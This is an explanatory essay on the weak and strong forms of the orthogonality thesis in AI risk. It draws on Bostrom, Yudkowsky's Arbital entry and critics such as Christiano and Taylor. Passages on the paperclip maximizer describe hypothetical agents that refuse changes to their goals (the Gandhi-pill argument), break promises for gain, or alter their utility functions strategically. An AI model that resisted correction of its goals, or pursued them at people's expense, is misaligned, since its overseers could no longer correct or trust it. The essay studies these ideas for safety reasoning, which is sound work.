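# The weak and strong forms of the orthogonality thesis

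## What the weak and strong forms claim

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, among the minds that could exist, an agent's intelligence does not determine what it wants. One very capable machine might work at curing disease and another at counting grains of sand, and making the second more intelligent would not by itself lead it to cure disease instead. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two orthogonal axes without moving along the other. The best-known statement of the thesis is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, divided the thesis into a weak form and a strong form that asserts considerably more.

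A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. If Anna saves money to travel, and travels only because she enjoys it, then saving is instrumental and the enjoyment is final. The thesis is only about final goals. Intelligence clearly affects instrumental goals, since much of intelligence is finding good means to an end.

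Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He distinguishes it from rationality, which some philosophers take to include having sensible ends. His example comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with ordinary concern for his own future except that he does not care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because his point requires only that the man could act on the preference with perfect competence. If "intelligent" meant "has reasonable goals", the thesis would be false by definition, but little would follow, because, as Yudkowsky points out, a machine able to surround a star with solar collectors has the same power whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

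The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Bostrom mentions it alongside a machine that calculates digits of pi forever. The paperclip maximizer would still value electricity, money and scientific research, but only because they could lead to more paperclips.

### Bostrom's statement

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", so that a possible agent's position on one does not fix its position on the other. In his view, an agent with "more or less any" final goal "could in principle" be almost as intelligent or unintelligent as you like. The "more or less" allows for minor exceptions. A system with very low intelligence may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

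Bostrom also argues that the thesis does not depend on David Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every fact, including moral facts, and still have no motive to act on them. If Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate on their own, the thesis could still be true, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring them.

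The phrase "could in principle" is harder to interpret because it has three possible meanings. It could mean only that the agent exists as a mathematical object, as a perfect chess player does even though nobody can write down all its moves. It could also mean that the agent could run on real hardware and think as well as a rival with a more ordinary goal, or that people could actually build it. Bostrom addresses the last meaning in a footnote, where he writes that the thesis implies that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but not that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for someone who knew how to make the intelligence part. "Logically possible" suggests bare mathematical existence. Yet Bostrom also says that intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal, which sounds like a claim about how well such agents would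 work. The paper does not address whether an odd goal might make an agent less effective.

### The two forms

Yudkowsky separates the question of whether an agent with a given goal is possible from the question of how difficult it would be to create. The weak form in the Arbital entry is that, because making paperclips is a tractable goal, "somewhere in the design space is an agent that optimizes that goal". The design space is the set of all possible minds or agent programs, whether or not anyone would build them. A goal is tractable if it is feasible to compute which outward actions would achieve it.

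The strong form adds that this agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient" or have "weird defects of reflectivity". Reflectivity is the capacity to examine one's own reasoning and aims. The entry also states more briefly that there is "no extra difficulty or complication" in the existence of an agent with a given goal, "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal". An agent whose final goal is easy to plan for can therefore be correspondingly simple and efficient.

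Both forms concern the whole design space, so a particular kind of program that can take on only a few goals is not a counterexample to either, since another kind might not have that limit. The weak form is easy to satisfy. For example, a program could simulate every course of action open to it, count the paperclips at the end of each, and carry out the one with the most. No physical computer could run this program on a problem of any significant size, but it belongs to the design space and pursues paperclips extremely well, which is enough for the weak form but doesn't support the strong one.

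Yudkowsky calls opponents of the weak form inevitablists. An inevitablist might hold that every AI will end up pursuing only its own survival, whatever its designers intended, or that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, find it stupid and come to value all sapient life instead. Both claims are false if even one capable AI that keeps the goal of maximizing paperclips is possible.

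### Aliens who pay for paperclips

The thought experiment behind the two forms goes like this. Strange aliens come to Earth and credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual trouble in responding. There are two questions of fact to answer:

- How many paperclips would result from following some particular policy?
- How can we find a policy for which that number is high?

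N(π) is the number of paperclips we expect a policy π to produce. The task is to estimate N for the policies we think of and to search for one with a high N. People already do this kind of planning for cars and wheat. The offer also wouldn't make us stupidly single-minded. We would still harvest food, because people who are starving can't make paperclips, and we would presumably invest heavily in metallurgy.

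If we remove the aliens and replace the hired humans with an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, the function N does not change. At a fixed price per paperclip, the policy with the highest expected payment also has the highest N, so the agent and the humans are looking for the same policy, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky concludes that the agent can do at least as well as you, or a superintelligent version of you, could do for pay.

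Nothing here depends on paperclips. Replace N with any utility function U, a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them, and the reasoning is the same, provided that somebody could make headway on U for a fee. (Some goals fail that proviso, and the thesis does not cover them.)

The example is persuasive partly because the payment gives us an ordinary human reason to make paperclips, so the goal no longer seems silly. For the same reason, the example cannot prove the strong form by itself. It shows that a mind with human motives can manage the planning when it is paid, but someone could accept this and still deny that the planning ability would survive a change of motive.

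Yudkowsky describes what would make that denial right. Suppose that any fully reflective mind, on examining a final goal of making paperclips, would see that the goal was pointless and drop it. A paperclip maximizer could then last only if some defect kept it from noticing. The defect would probably cause other problems, since a mind that cannot properly examine its own goals may also be bad at correcting its methods or designing a better version of itself. A galactic superintelligence that the aliens paid to make paperclips would not need this defect, because it could know that paperclips are pointless and still make them for the fee. If the hired mind could always be much more intelligent and strategic than the one that wants paperclips for their own sake, the strong form would be false. The weak form could still be true, because a less intelligent paperclip maximizer that is good enough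 at its job might still be a possible design.

The Arbital entry defines tractability to cover only the search for outward actions that bring about outward results. It doesn't count the trouble of staying devoted to paperclips as part of the difficulty of the goal, which would make the strong form true by definition. If it turned out to be peculiarly hard for an agent to work out how to keep its goal, or how to design a successor that shares it, whenever the goal was anything other than kindness to all sapient life, Yudkowsky would count that as evidence against the thesis. The strong form could therefore turn out to be false, and defending it takes further arguments about whether unusual goals make agents less efficient.

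### From "creating" to "existence"

The strong form used to deny that there was any extra difficulty "in creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal". The current text replaces "creating" with "the existence of" and "to pursue" with "that pursues". The revision history of the AI Alignment Forum's copy of the entry, *Orthogonality Thesis*, lists an edit by Yudkowsky on 19 November 2023 that added 28 characters and removed 17, which exactly matches this change.

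This small edit affects what the thesis commits anyone to. Creating is something people do, with particular tools and limited knowledge, so a reader of the old wording could fairly take the strong form to mean that, among equally tractable goals, none is harder to build into an agent than any other, or even that a haphazard way of making agents would produce one goal as readily as another. Both ideas are hard to believe and hard to reconcile with Bostrom's paper, in which he argues that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

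Replacing "creating" with "existence" removes that tension, because the comparison is then between finished agents. A mind that cared about human flourishing might take decades longer to build than one that cared about counting sand, but think just as well once it existed.

The edit looks to me-too readers of the old text like a retreat, but it is more plausibly a clarification.

An earlier revision had already changed the entry in the same direction. Its wording went from denying any added difficulty in "specifying an agent" to referring to "the necessary internal cognition" of the agent, meaning the thinking the agent itself would have to do.

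Yudkowsky also restated the thesis on Twitter. If a superintelligence could calculate how to fill a galaxy with paperclips, he wrote, then one that actually goes ahead and fills it can exist "just as easily". The AI researcher Nora Belrose linked to the tweet and called the thesis trivial, false or confused. The LessWrong post *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* discusses the dispute. One commenter there found the tweet trivially correct if "calculate" means working out the actions down to the last detail, but still useful because it is obviously right and implies that something could make the paperclips.

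The condition about detail seems to me the important part. If the calculation already contains every action, turning the calculator into an agent takes little more than connecting its output to some machinery. But real plans rarely specify every action in advance. A superintelligence filling a galaxy with paperclips would have to keep thinking as events unfolded, for a very long time, and perhaps redesign itself along the way. In that case, "just as easily" amounts to the whole strong form, because it requires a mind that wants paperclips to keep thinking as well as one that only answers questions about them.

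### The size of the design space

A simpler argument for the weak form doesn't rely on aliens. Human minds are all very similar. Bostrom compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem vastly different to us but whose brains would be hard to tell apart by sight. The space of possible minds is enormously larger than the space of human minds, so it surely includes one that wants paperclips.

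In Yudkowsky's example, it takes a million bits to specify a mind, so there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds. Each one is a chance for the statement "some mind has property P" to be true and for "no mind has property P" to be false.

The same argument can be made for any P, even the belief that 2 + 2 = 5. Minds with that belief may exist, but we would expect them to be weak, hampered by other defects, or more complicated to specify than minds that can add. Someone who finds the desire for paperclips just as bizarre as that belief can say the same of paperclip maximizers. Yudkowsky concedes in the Arbital entry that, for such a sceptic, the size of the design space supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. The entry does not define that version, but it presumably claims only that some mind has the goal, however feeble that mind may be. The weak form requires a mind that has the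 goal and is also good at pursuing it, and the number of possible minds does not show that any mind meets both conditions.

Geraschenko (2016) makes a similar objection in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on the entry. There are infinitely many integers, but it can be proved that none has two distinct prime factorizations. Likewise, the space of minds may be vast without containing every mind we can describe, and there may be theorems showing that high cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. Yudkowsky replied that the size argument was never meant as a complete proof. If it were, it would prove too much, including the existence of powerful agents with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. He values the argument because it weakens the bad habit of asking what "the AI" will want, as though AIs were a single foreign tribe.

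I think the orthogonality thesis gives us reason to distrust confident claims about all possible minds, but little reason to believe in any particular one.

The arithmetic test also helps separate better arguments from worse ones. One argument, loosely inspired by Hume, is that whenever a mind judges curing cancer to be better than making paperclips, something inside the mind causes that judgment, and a mind with different causes inside it would judge differently. This is true, but it is equally true of the judgment that 2 + 2 = 4, so the argument is no stronger than the one from size. The alien example is better, because engineers who accept a fee for paperclips can still add, whereas engineers who believed that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon build bridges that fell down. The false belief makes the calculations behind every plan wrong, while a preference for paperclips appears to affect only the choice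 among plans once the calculations are done.

### Four claims to keep apart

People who argue about orthogonality often have different propositions in mind. For a superintelligent paperclip maximizer there are at least these:

- Such an agent is possible.
- It costs nothing extra, in complexity or efficiency, beyond what its goal requires.
- Engineers could easily build it with present methods.
- Somebody is likely to build it.

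The weak form is the claim that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. The strong form is the claim that pursuing such a goal adds no complication to the agent beyond what the goal itself requires. Neither is about how easy such agents are to build or how likely they are to exist, and *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* warns against treating an unfriendly AI as likely because it is possible in theory.

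A claim also doesn't necessarily imply the ones before it. Present methods might readily produce a paperclip maximizer with a crippling blind spot. The agent would then be easy to build, but the strong form would be false. Or the agent might be very hard to build on purpose but still likely to appear, because many people were trying to build something else and getting it wrong.

The Arbital entry has separate names for some claims about how agents can be built. "Value loadability" is the claim that at least one method within human reach lets its users choose an advanced agent's utility function. "Pragmatic inevitability" is the claim that almost all feasible methods produce agents that behave as if they were optimizing a particular goal G, perhaps among others. Pragmatic inevitability and the strong form could both be true. The design space would then contain perfectly efficient agents with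 all sorts of goals, but human engineers would keep building ones that pursue G.

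## Which goals the thesis leaves out

Both forms of the thesis apply to "almost any" goal. Most of the exceptions follow from the condition, in the story of the aliens, that somebody could make progress on the goal if paid.

### Goals nobody could pursue for pay

Arbital's example of an intractable goal is to make the SHA512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any file into a string of 512 bits. Changing one bit of the file scrambles the whole output, and nobody knows a better way to get 512 zeros than to keep trying inputs, each with a chance of about 1 in 2^512. The agent would also need to know and control the state of every particle in existence, including the ones it is made of. As far as anyone could tell, every policy would be equally good, so intelligence would not help, and neither would the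 offer of a huge reward for each success.

Other goals are contradictory. No agent, however intelligent, can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Geraschenko asked about a less clear case, an agent that wants as much phlogiston as possible. Early chemists thought burning things gave off this substance, but it doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied that he did not think the answer for phlogiston differs from the answer for paperclips, and pointed to the problem of what an agent does when its ontology, the categories it uses to describe the world, turns out to be wrong.

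These goals are not counterexamples to the strong form, even without a special exemption. Someone paid to work on the hash would do no better than chance, and neither would an agent that wanted it for its own sake. The strong form's comparison between the two is therefore trivially true.

### Goals about the agent's own reasons

Arbital also excludes goals such as "Make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips", where "terminal" means final. Two agents could run identical paperclip factories and only one of them meet this goal, because it depends on why they make the paperclips.

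The alien argument fails here because it relied on a score that did not depend on anyone's motives. If the score depends partly on what goes on inside the agent, replacing the engineer with an agent that has other motives can change it even when every outward action stays the same.

The thesis also leaves out the goal of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. This goal is easy to state, but it seems likely to handicap an agent that has it. The false belief could spoil any plan that relies on arithmetic unless the agent keeps it separate from the rest of its thinking, and that separation is the sort of extra complication that the strong form rules out. Maybe a clever design could do this with little added complexity. The thesis doesn't depend on whether one can, because it covers only goals that specify results and leave the method of thinking open.

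### Goals that a mind cannot hold

In *General purpose intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis but begins by conceding that, "taken literally", it is false. One of his counterexamples uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the statement that would be unprovable for a more intelligent version of itself. Becoming more intelligent doesn't help, because the goal then refers to a version more intelligent still.

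Armstrong also gives Bostrom's example of an agent that wants to be unintelligent, and adds that it is hard to see how such an agent became intelligent in the first place. Another of his examples is an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot. He also excludes goals so large that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that takes five years to consult each time.

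Armstrong calls the remaining claim the restricted orthogonality thesis. Under this thesis, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not intrinsically refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong also gives up the idea that an agent could move freely from one combination of goal and intelligence to another, and claims only that the combinations can exist.

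If "feasible complexity" means "whatever complexity doesn't cripple an agent", the thesis would exclude any goal that turned out to cripple agents, and nothing could count as evidence against it. We can avoid this by measuring the goal's complexity separately, for instance by comparing the memory the goal takes up with the memory the agent has.

A mind can become too simple to have its goal, so Armstrong is a little too quick when he concentrates on high intelligence on the grounds that one can always make an agent stupider. Bostrom notes that an agent may count as having a goal only if the goal is functionally integrated with how it makes decisions. Writing "cure cancer" into a thermostat's memory would not make the thermostat want to cure cancer. It would also have to identify which outcomes are closer to a cure and adjust its behaviour accordingly, which takes memory, processing power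 and perhaps intelligence.

Bostrom's 2012 paper called such constraints "weak", but he dropped the word from the corresponding passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Lincoln Cannon compares the two versions in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) and argues that the qualifications, strictly speaking, defeat Bostrom's point, because vast numbers of goals cannot be combined with vast numbers of minds. He is right to object to the picture of intelligence and goals as two independent axes, since very simple minds cannot have very complicated goals.

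But the thesis does not leave out very intelligent minds with very simple goals. In an online exchange, *As to "no reason to get complicated", how would you know?*, one commenter says that people can easily work out what a cow is trying to do, and could pursue its aims very well if they wanted nothing else. The reply is that humans may be too simple to know whether a superintelligence's goals would get complicated. That is a fair question about which goals a superintelligence is likely to have, but the thesis requires only that it could have a simple one. The weak form requires only that, for each goal, some agent could pursue it effectively, so it can be true even if a worm cannot want to cure cancer.

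### Holding a goal and achieving it

People hold goals they cannot achieve. For about two thousand years, geometers tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and straightedge. They understood what they wanted, but in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it can't be done. Similarly, the hash goal fits in one sentence, but nobody can make progress on it.

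A goal can also be easy to carry out but too complex for an agent to hold. Suppose an agent wants to lay a trillion coloured tiles in an order that follows no pattern. Laying each tile is easy, but a small mind could not store the list that gives the order. Armstrong's limit on complexity concerns whether an agent can hold a goal, while Arbital's notion of tractability concerns whether it can achieve one.

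A mind can sometimes get around the first limit by having a goal that refers to something written elsewhere. In the comments on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of an agent that wants whatever is written in a certain envelope. Even a limited mind could hold that goal, however long the letter inside is, but it would have to read the letter, or find someone who could, before using the contents to guide its plans.

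Geraschenko complained that the argument from tractability seemed to be about how hard different goals are to accomplish, not how hard they are to hold. This is a fair criticism of the alien story, which covers only planning.

### Why the cost of keeping a goal counts against the thesis

Arbital's definition of tractability excludes the difficulty of staying committed to a goal. If the definition included this difficulty, and researchers discovered that a paperclip maximizer needs ten times as much computing power as other agents just to keep wanting paperclips, then paperclips would be a less tractable goal than we had thought. Neither this discovery nor any other could refute the strong form. Yudkowsky instead wants the thesis to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition".

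There is also a principled reason to draw the line there. The hired superintelligence can build successors that share its ordinary values, and they can all make paperclips for as long as the aliens pay, without wanting paperclips for their own sake. If it were especially hard to design a successor that did want them for their own sake, only the paperclip maximizer would face that difficulty. The difficulty would come from wanting paperclips rather than from making them, and under the strong form no such difficulty exists.

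### What AIXI-tl can and cannot want

AIXI is a mathematical formula for an ideal agent that considers every computable world its observations might come from and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can evaluate the formula, but a computer could in principle run AIXI-tl, a version with limits on time and program length. Arbital notes that AIXI-tl can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Making it care about creating massive diamonds in the outside world would not be easy.

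Armstrong seems to disagree. He writes that AIXI and its computable variants work with any utility function, and concludes that the thesis is trivially true in the extreme theoretical case. The disagreement comes from what a utility function takes as input. AIXI-tl can maximize any score it can calculate from what it sees. It can't calculate the number of diamonds in the world this way, because a room full of diamonds and a good enough film of one would look the same to its camera. So AIXI-tl supports the thesis for goals about sensory data, and Armstrong needs another design to support it for other goals.

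AIXI-tl's limitation does not refute the thesis, because AIXI-tl is only one design among many. A program that models the world directly and counts the diamonds in the model does not have this limitation. Refuting the thesis for diamonds would require showing that every powerful design, or at least every efficient one, has it.

### Weak and strong in different environments

"Weak" and "strong" also have a second meaning in this debate. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) ask whether an agent can keep both its goal and its level of intelligence in a given environment. Their strong thesis is that in every environment, more or less any goal is compatible with more or less any level of intelligence. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any such pair, the two are compatible in at least one environment.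 Yudkowsky's distinction is about whether an unusual goal makes an agent more complicated or less efficient, so someone could accept his strong form and reject theirs.

Miller and colleagues argue against their strong thesis with cases in which an intelligent AI has good reason to change its own goal. In one of these, a woman named Alice can play Nice or Mean, and a paperclip maximizer promises her a reward if she plays Nice. They give no figures, so suppose that:

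- If Alice plays Nice, it costs her $2 and the AI gains 100 paperclips.
- The reward is worth $5 to Alice and costs the AI 30 paperclips.
- If Alice plays Mean, nobody gains or loses anything.

Once Alice has played Nice, the AI can pay her and end up with 70 paperclips, or break its promise and keep all 100. It wants only paperclips, so it will break the promise. Alice can predict this and would lose $2 by playing Nice, so she plays Mean and the AI gets nothing.

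Now suppose Alice first sees the AI change its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips. Paying Alice now scores 70 and cheating her scores 100 − 50 = 50, so the AI will pay. Alice knows this and plays Nice, for a profit of $3. The AI gets 70 paperclips instead of none, so giving up its old goal led to a better result by the standard of that goal.

A less intelligent AI might never have noticed this opportunity. The AI's final goal therefore depends partly on its intelligence, so Miller and colleagues say the case counts against strong orthogonality. The AI has a reason to change its goal only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason, so their weak thesis still holds. By contrast, Miller and colleagues expect that an AI among many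 equal competitors on the edge of survival would, under certain plausible conditions, abandon almost all of its original goal.

One of the referees, whose reports appear with *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, asked why the AI could not behave better while keeping its old goal. Miller and colleagues answer with a villain who holds a gun to your head, reads your utility function with a scanner and will shoot unless it changes, so changing only your behaviour would not save you. The referee accepted the example but doubted that it generalizes. Another referee brought up updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have been best to adopt in advance. Such an agent could pay Alice and still want nothing but paperclips. Miller and colleagues did not include this possibility in the paper.

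It also matters for Yudkowsky's strong form. If the aliens hired an engineer whom everyone knew to hate breaking promises, Alice would trust the engineer, who would get 70 paperclips, while the plain paperclip maximizer would get none. The maximizer can match the engineer only if it can bind itself, for example through an enforceable contract or a decision procedure that Alice can inspect. The paper in which Bostrom stated the thesis already describes agents that adopt keeping commitments as a final goal and let others verify it, so he evidently did not think that this refuted the thesis. The case shows that an agent may have reason to drop a goal, which is compatible with highly intelligent agents having that goal.

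### Circular preferences

Geraschenko's objection about circular preferences applies to more than the argument from the size of the design space. Defenders of the thesis told him that agents with such preferences do not count, because the preferences are not in "goal space". He replied that goal space very likely has other restrictions, which an agent would discover once it understood things like symmetry. He thinks the thesis is probably false if goal space contains every goal that our present understanding of intelligence does not exclude. If goal space is instead defined as whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is a tautology.

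The usual objection to circular preferences is that they lose the agent money. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again and three cents less. Circular preferences also can't be written as a utility function, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

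Yudkowsky replied that it isn't clear why the exclusion matters. He said every argument he knows of that depends on orthogonality still works if we consider only agents without circular preferences, since these should still include both a friendly agent and a paperclip maximizer. He added that the later arguments for the thesis, such as the one from reflective stability (an agent's tendency to keep its goals when it could change them), do not support circular preferences.

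The first part of this reply is convincing about circular preferences. The alien test also helps answer the charge of tautology. Aliens who pay by outcome need a price for each outcome, and prices can't rank outcomes in a circle. We can therefore exclude circular preferences without first finding out which goals powerful agents can have. Wanting paperclips passes the same test, so the claim that a powerful agent could want them is not a tautology and might be false.

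The reply does less to answer Geraschenko's suspicion that there are more restrictions to find. He pointed out that an agent may try to preserve its preferences but be unable to become arbitrarily powerful while keeping them. An agent that insisted on keeping its circular preferences would keep losing a cent at every swap. Even a goal that has a utility function might limit an agent's power in some less obvious way, and the goal could still pass the alien test.

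## Whether an unusual goal makes an agent less capable

If the strong form is true, a paperclip maximizer can make paperclips at least as well as a superintelligence hired to make them. It would do worse if wanting paperclips led it to neglect useful research, or if keeping its goal took effort away from its other work.

### Science without curiosity

A paperclip maximizer would study physics if it predicted that doing so would lead to more paperclips, even though it does not value knowledge for its own sake. Yudkowsky argues in the Arbital entry that anyone who expects it to miss electromagnetism while a more curious rival discovers it is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does. If we can see that the research would eventually lead to more paperclips, an agent that predicts at least as well as we do can see it too. Similarly, fetching milk from the fridge because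 you want to drink it isn't much harder than fetching it because you like fetching milk.

The same applies to deciding what to think about. No agent has time to consider every question or run every experiment, so it has to rank them. A paperclip maximizer doesn't need a love of knowledge to do this, because it can rank them by the factual question of which would lead to the most paperclips.

A curious agent explores without first working out what each line of research is worth, which saves time and sometimes leads to discoveries nobody would have predicted. A paperclip maximizer that first worked out how much each line of research would help it make paperclips would lack this advantage, but it could copy the habit once it noticed that curious researchers make more discoveries. I think a lack of curiosity is therefore a small handicap at most, though an unusual goal may cause others.

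### Gandhi and the pill

In the argument from reflective stability, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows what it does and doesn't want people to be murdered, so he refuses it. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to turn itself into an agent that cared about all sapient life, because that agent would make fewer paperclips.

The argument is stronger for goals than for false beliefs, though a sceptic might say it works equally well for both. An agent that thinks the sky is green won't want to become one that thinks it is blue, since it expects the new belief to be false. But an agent that thinks the sky is probably green has a reason to look up, and to change its mind if it sees blue. A paperclip maximizer has no similar reason to make its desire for paperclips depend on what it sees, because doing so would not usually lead to more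 paperclips.

The pill example shows that an agent has a motive to keep its goal, but Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does. An agent that redesigns its own mind may not be able to foresee how each change will affect its goals, and checking could take a lot of resources. For this reason, Geraschenko could be right that keeping a goal may limit an agent's power.

### Agents on paper

The thesis is plainly true of agents that exist only as formulas. They can rank outcomes by any utility function their author chooses, as can the program that simulates every course of action open to it, so they need not come to value sapient life.

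The simplest formulas describe agents that cannot modify themselves, so they do not rule out that self-reflection would force a particular goal on an agent. Researchers later studied "tiling" agents, which can build successors that share their goal. According to Arbital, the most advanced of these as of early 2017 could reflect on themselves, keep their goals and handle uncertainty about mathematics, and they still allowed a free choice of utility function. Their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. For a size of 10, 2^(2^10) is already about 10^308 steps, far more than any computer could perform.

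Yudkowsky says that anyone who still expects all AIs to value sapient life must now claim that researchers can make such procedures efficient for protecting life but not for making paperclips. This is a good reply to that opponent, who has given no reason for the difference, but it is weaker as evidence for the strong form. If wanting paperclips doubled the computation an agent needed, the increase would make no practical difference to a procedure that already takes 10^308 steps, but it would matter a great deal for an agent that could actually run.

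It may be harder to give an efficient agent a new goal. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes a planner with three separate parts: a model of the world, a reward function that ranks outcomes, and a search for the best plan. Engineers could replace the reward function and the other two parts would still work. But planning everything from scratch is slow, so engineers often train a system to choose actions directly from what it observes. Such a system is fast, but what it has learned may be useless for any other goal, much as a driver who has memorized the way to work may not know how to get anywhere else.

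Millidge applies this only to what he calls orthogonality at runtime, the ability of one system to switch between goals while it operates. The strong form doesn't require that ability. A paperclip maximizer could be just as specialized for paperclips as its rivals are for their own goals, and just as fast. But formal models of agents accept any utility function because they keep the goal separate from the rest of the agent. If efficient agents tend to lack that separation, we can't simply assume that what is true of the models is true of them.

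### How efficient is efficient enough?

Arbital let readers vote on how probable a claim was, and Yudkowsky put the orthogonality thesis at 99%. In a comment on the entry, Christiano (2015) called that figure "clearly crazy" if the thesis was about efficient agents and not just a dumb search with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced.

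Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the maximizer's relative efficiency approaches 1 as it becomes more sophisticated. If 50% efficiency were enough, he would call the thesis very likely, but he still thought 99% confidence was too high. The only robust argument he knew of for the thesis was that unbounded agents are probably orthogonal, and that argument does not address efficiency.

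An agent can meet one standard and not the other, no matter how advanced it becomes. Suppose the agent needs a fixed amount of computing to keep wanting paperclips. That amount becomes a negligible share of the total as the agent grows, so the agent meets both standards. If wanting paperclips always takes 5% of the agent's resources, the agent meets Yudkowsky's standard but never Christiano's.

Would a permanent 5% loss matter? Christiano offered a toy model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of a factor of 2. If the projects' luck is independent, the difference between their logarithms has a standard deviation of √2 × ln 2, or about 0.98. A project with a 5% handicap then wins with probability

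Φ(ln 0.95 / 0.98) = Φ(−0.052) ≈ 48%

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Christiano gives only this figure. Putting 0.5 in place of 0.95 in the same formula shows that a project with a 50% handicap would win about 24% of the time.

He also noted that the handicap matters more when there are more competitors or when luck averages out over time. In a contest between ten projects, a 5% handicap lowers one project's chance of winning from 10% to about 8.9%, a larger proportional loss than in a contest between two. If there are only two projects but luck averages out until its standard deviation is a factor of 1.1, the handicapped project wins only 35% of the time.

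Christiano called a 5% loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic". His practical reason for aiming for full efficiency anyway was that people can easily persuade themselves that an approach is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective.

### How the strong form could fail

In the same exchange on Arbital, Christiano described three ways in which the thesis could turn out to be false.

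One way an unusual goal could make an agent less capable is by requiring it to control its own parts. A powerful mind might contain many processes, some of them better at spreading copies of themselves than at serving the mind's overall goal. A paperclip maximizer would have to restrain these processes. An agent that only wanted to expand its influence could put less effort into this and let its character change to match whichever processes spread best.

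Alternatively, the most useful algorithms may work by optimizing something the agent senses, such as a reward signal. Making them maximize the number of paperclips in the world instead might use up a constant fraction of the agent's resources. This loss would be permanent, like the 5% in the toy model, though nobody knows how large it would be.

The remaining possibility is that every medium-sized part of a mind has to reflect the agent's goal to some extent. More complicated goals would then take at least slightly more work to pursue. The agent could use a short reference to a goal stored elsewhere, but even the reference might be longer than the simplest goals. If the thesis is literally true, though, an agent can do enormous amounts of internal computation that would be much the same whatever it wanted.

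Christiano thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to handicap an agent, which makes sense if the handicap comes from a goal's complexity. He put less weight on any of these possibilities than on the general point that nobody understands efficient minds well enough to be 99% sure on this question. I agree with that point. The arguments from curiosity and the pill remove some reasons to expect a handicap, but they don't limit how large it could be.

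### Measuring complication in bits

"No extra complication" is a vague phrase. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor gives it a more exact reading in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, using description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something. On this reading, the strong form implies roughly that

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + c

where K is description length and c is a constant. If the intelligence takes a million bits and the goal takes 1,000, the whole agent should take about 1,001,000 bits plus a constant for joining them.

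Simple goals could still be more likely than complex ones, even with no special connection to intelligence. Suppose each additional bit halves the probability of an agent's program, a common assumption in theories of inductive reasoning. A 1,000-bit goal would then be 2^20, or about a million, times as likely as a 1,020-bit goal. The ratio would be the same at every level of intelligence, because the bits for intelligence cancel out.

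Description length also doesn't measure speed. A program that simulates every possible course of action and counts the resulting paperclips is very short, and changing its goal changes its length by about the length of the goal. The program fits the equation well but could never run on a real problem. The equation therefore measures only an agent's complexity, while the strong form also requires the agent to be efficient.

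### Taylor's objections

Taylor rejects both the strong form and the opposite view, that all agents' final goals become the same as intelligence increases. Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without making all agents want the same thing.

One of Taylor's objections is based on bounded rationality, the fact that real agents have limited computing power. Less intelligent agents tend to have inconsistent preferences, while more intelligent ones tend to notice and remove inconsistencies that are losing them money. An agent's preferences are therefore connected with its intelligence. This is a good objection to the view that intelligence and goals vary independently, but a weaker one to the claim that a highly intelligent agent could want paperclips, since that preference is already consistent.

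Logical induction, a harder case, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, by running a betting market among computer programs. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and the market can settle on almost any probability for these, so these probabilities look a little like freely chosen goals. But they still shift as the market runs longer. If an agent represented its goals in the same way, its judgments about which outcomes were good would shift too.

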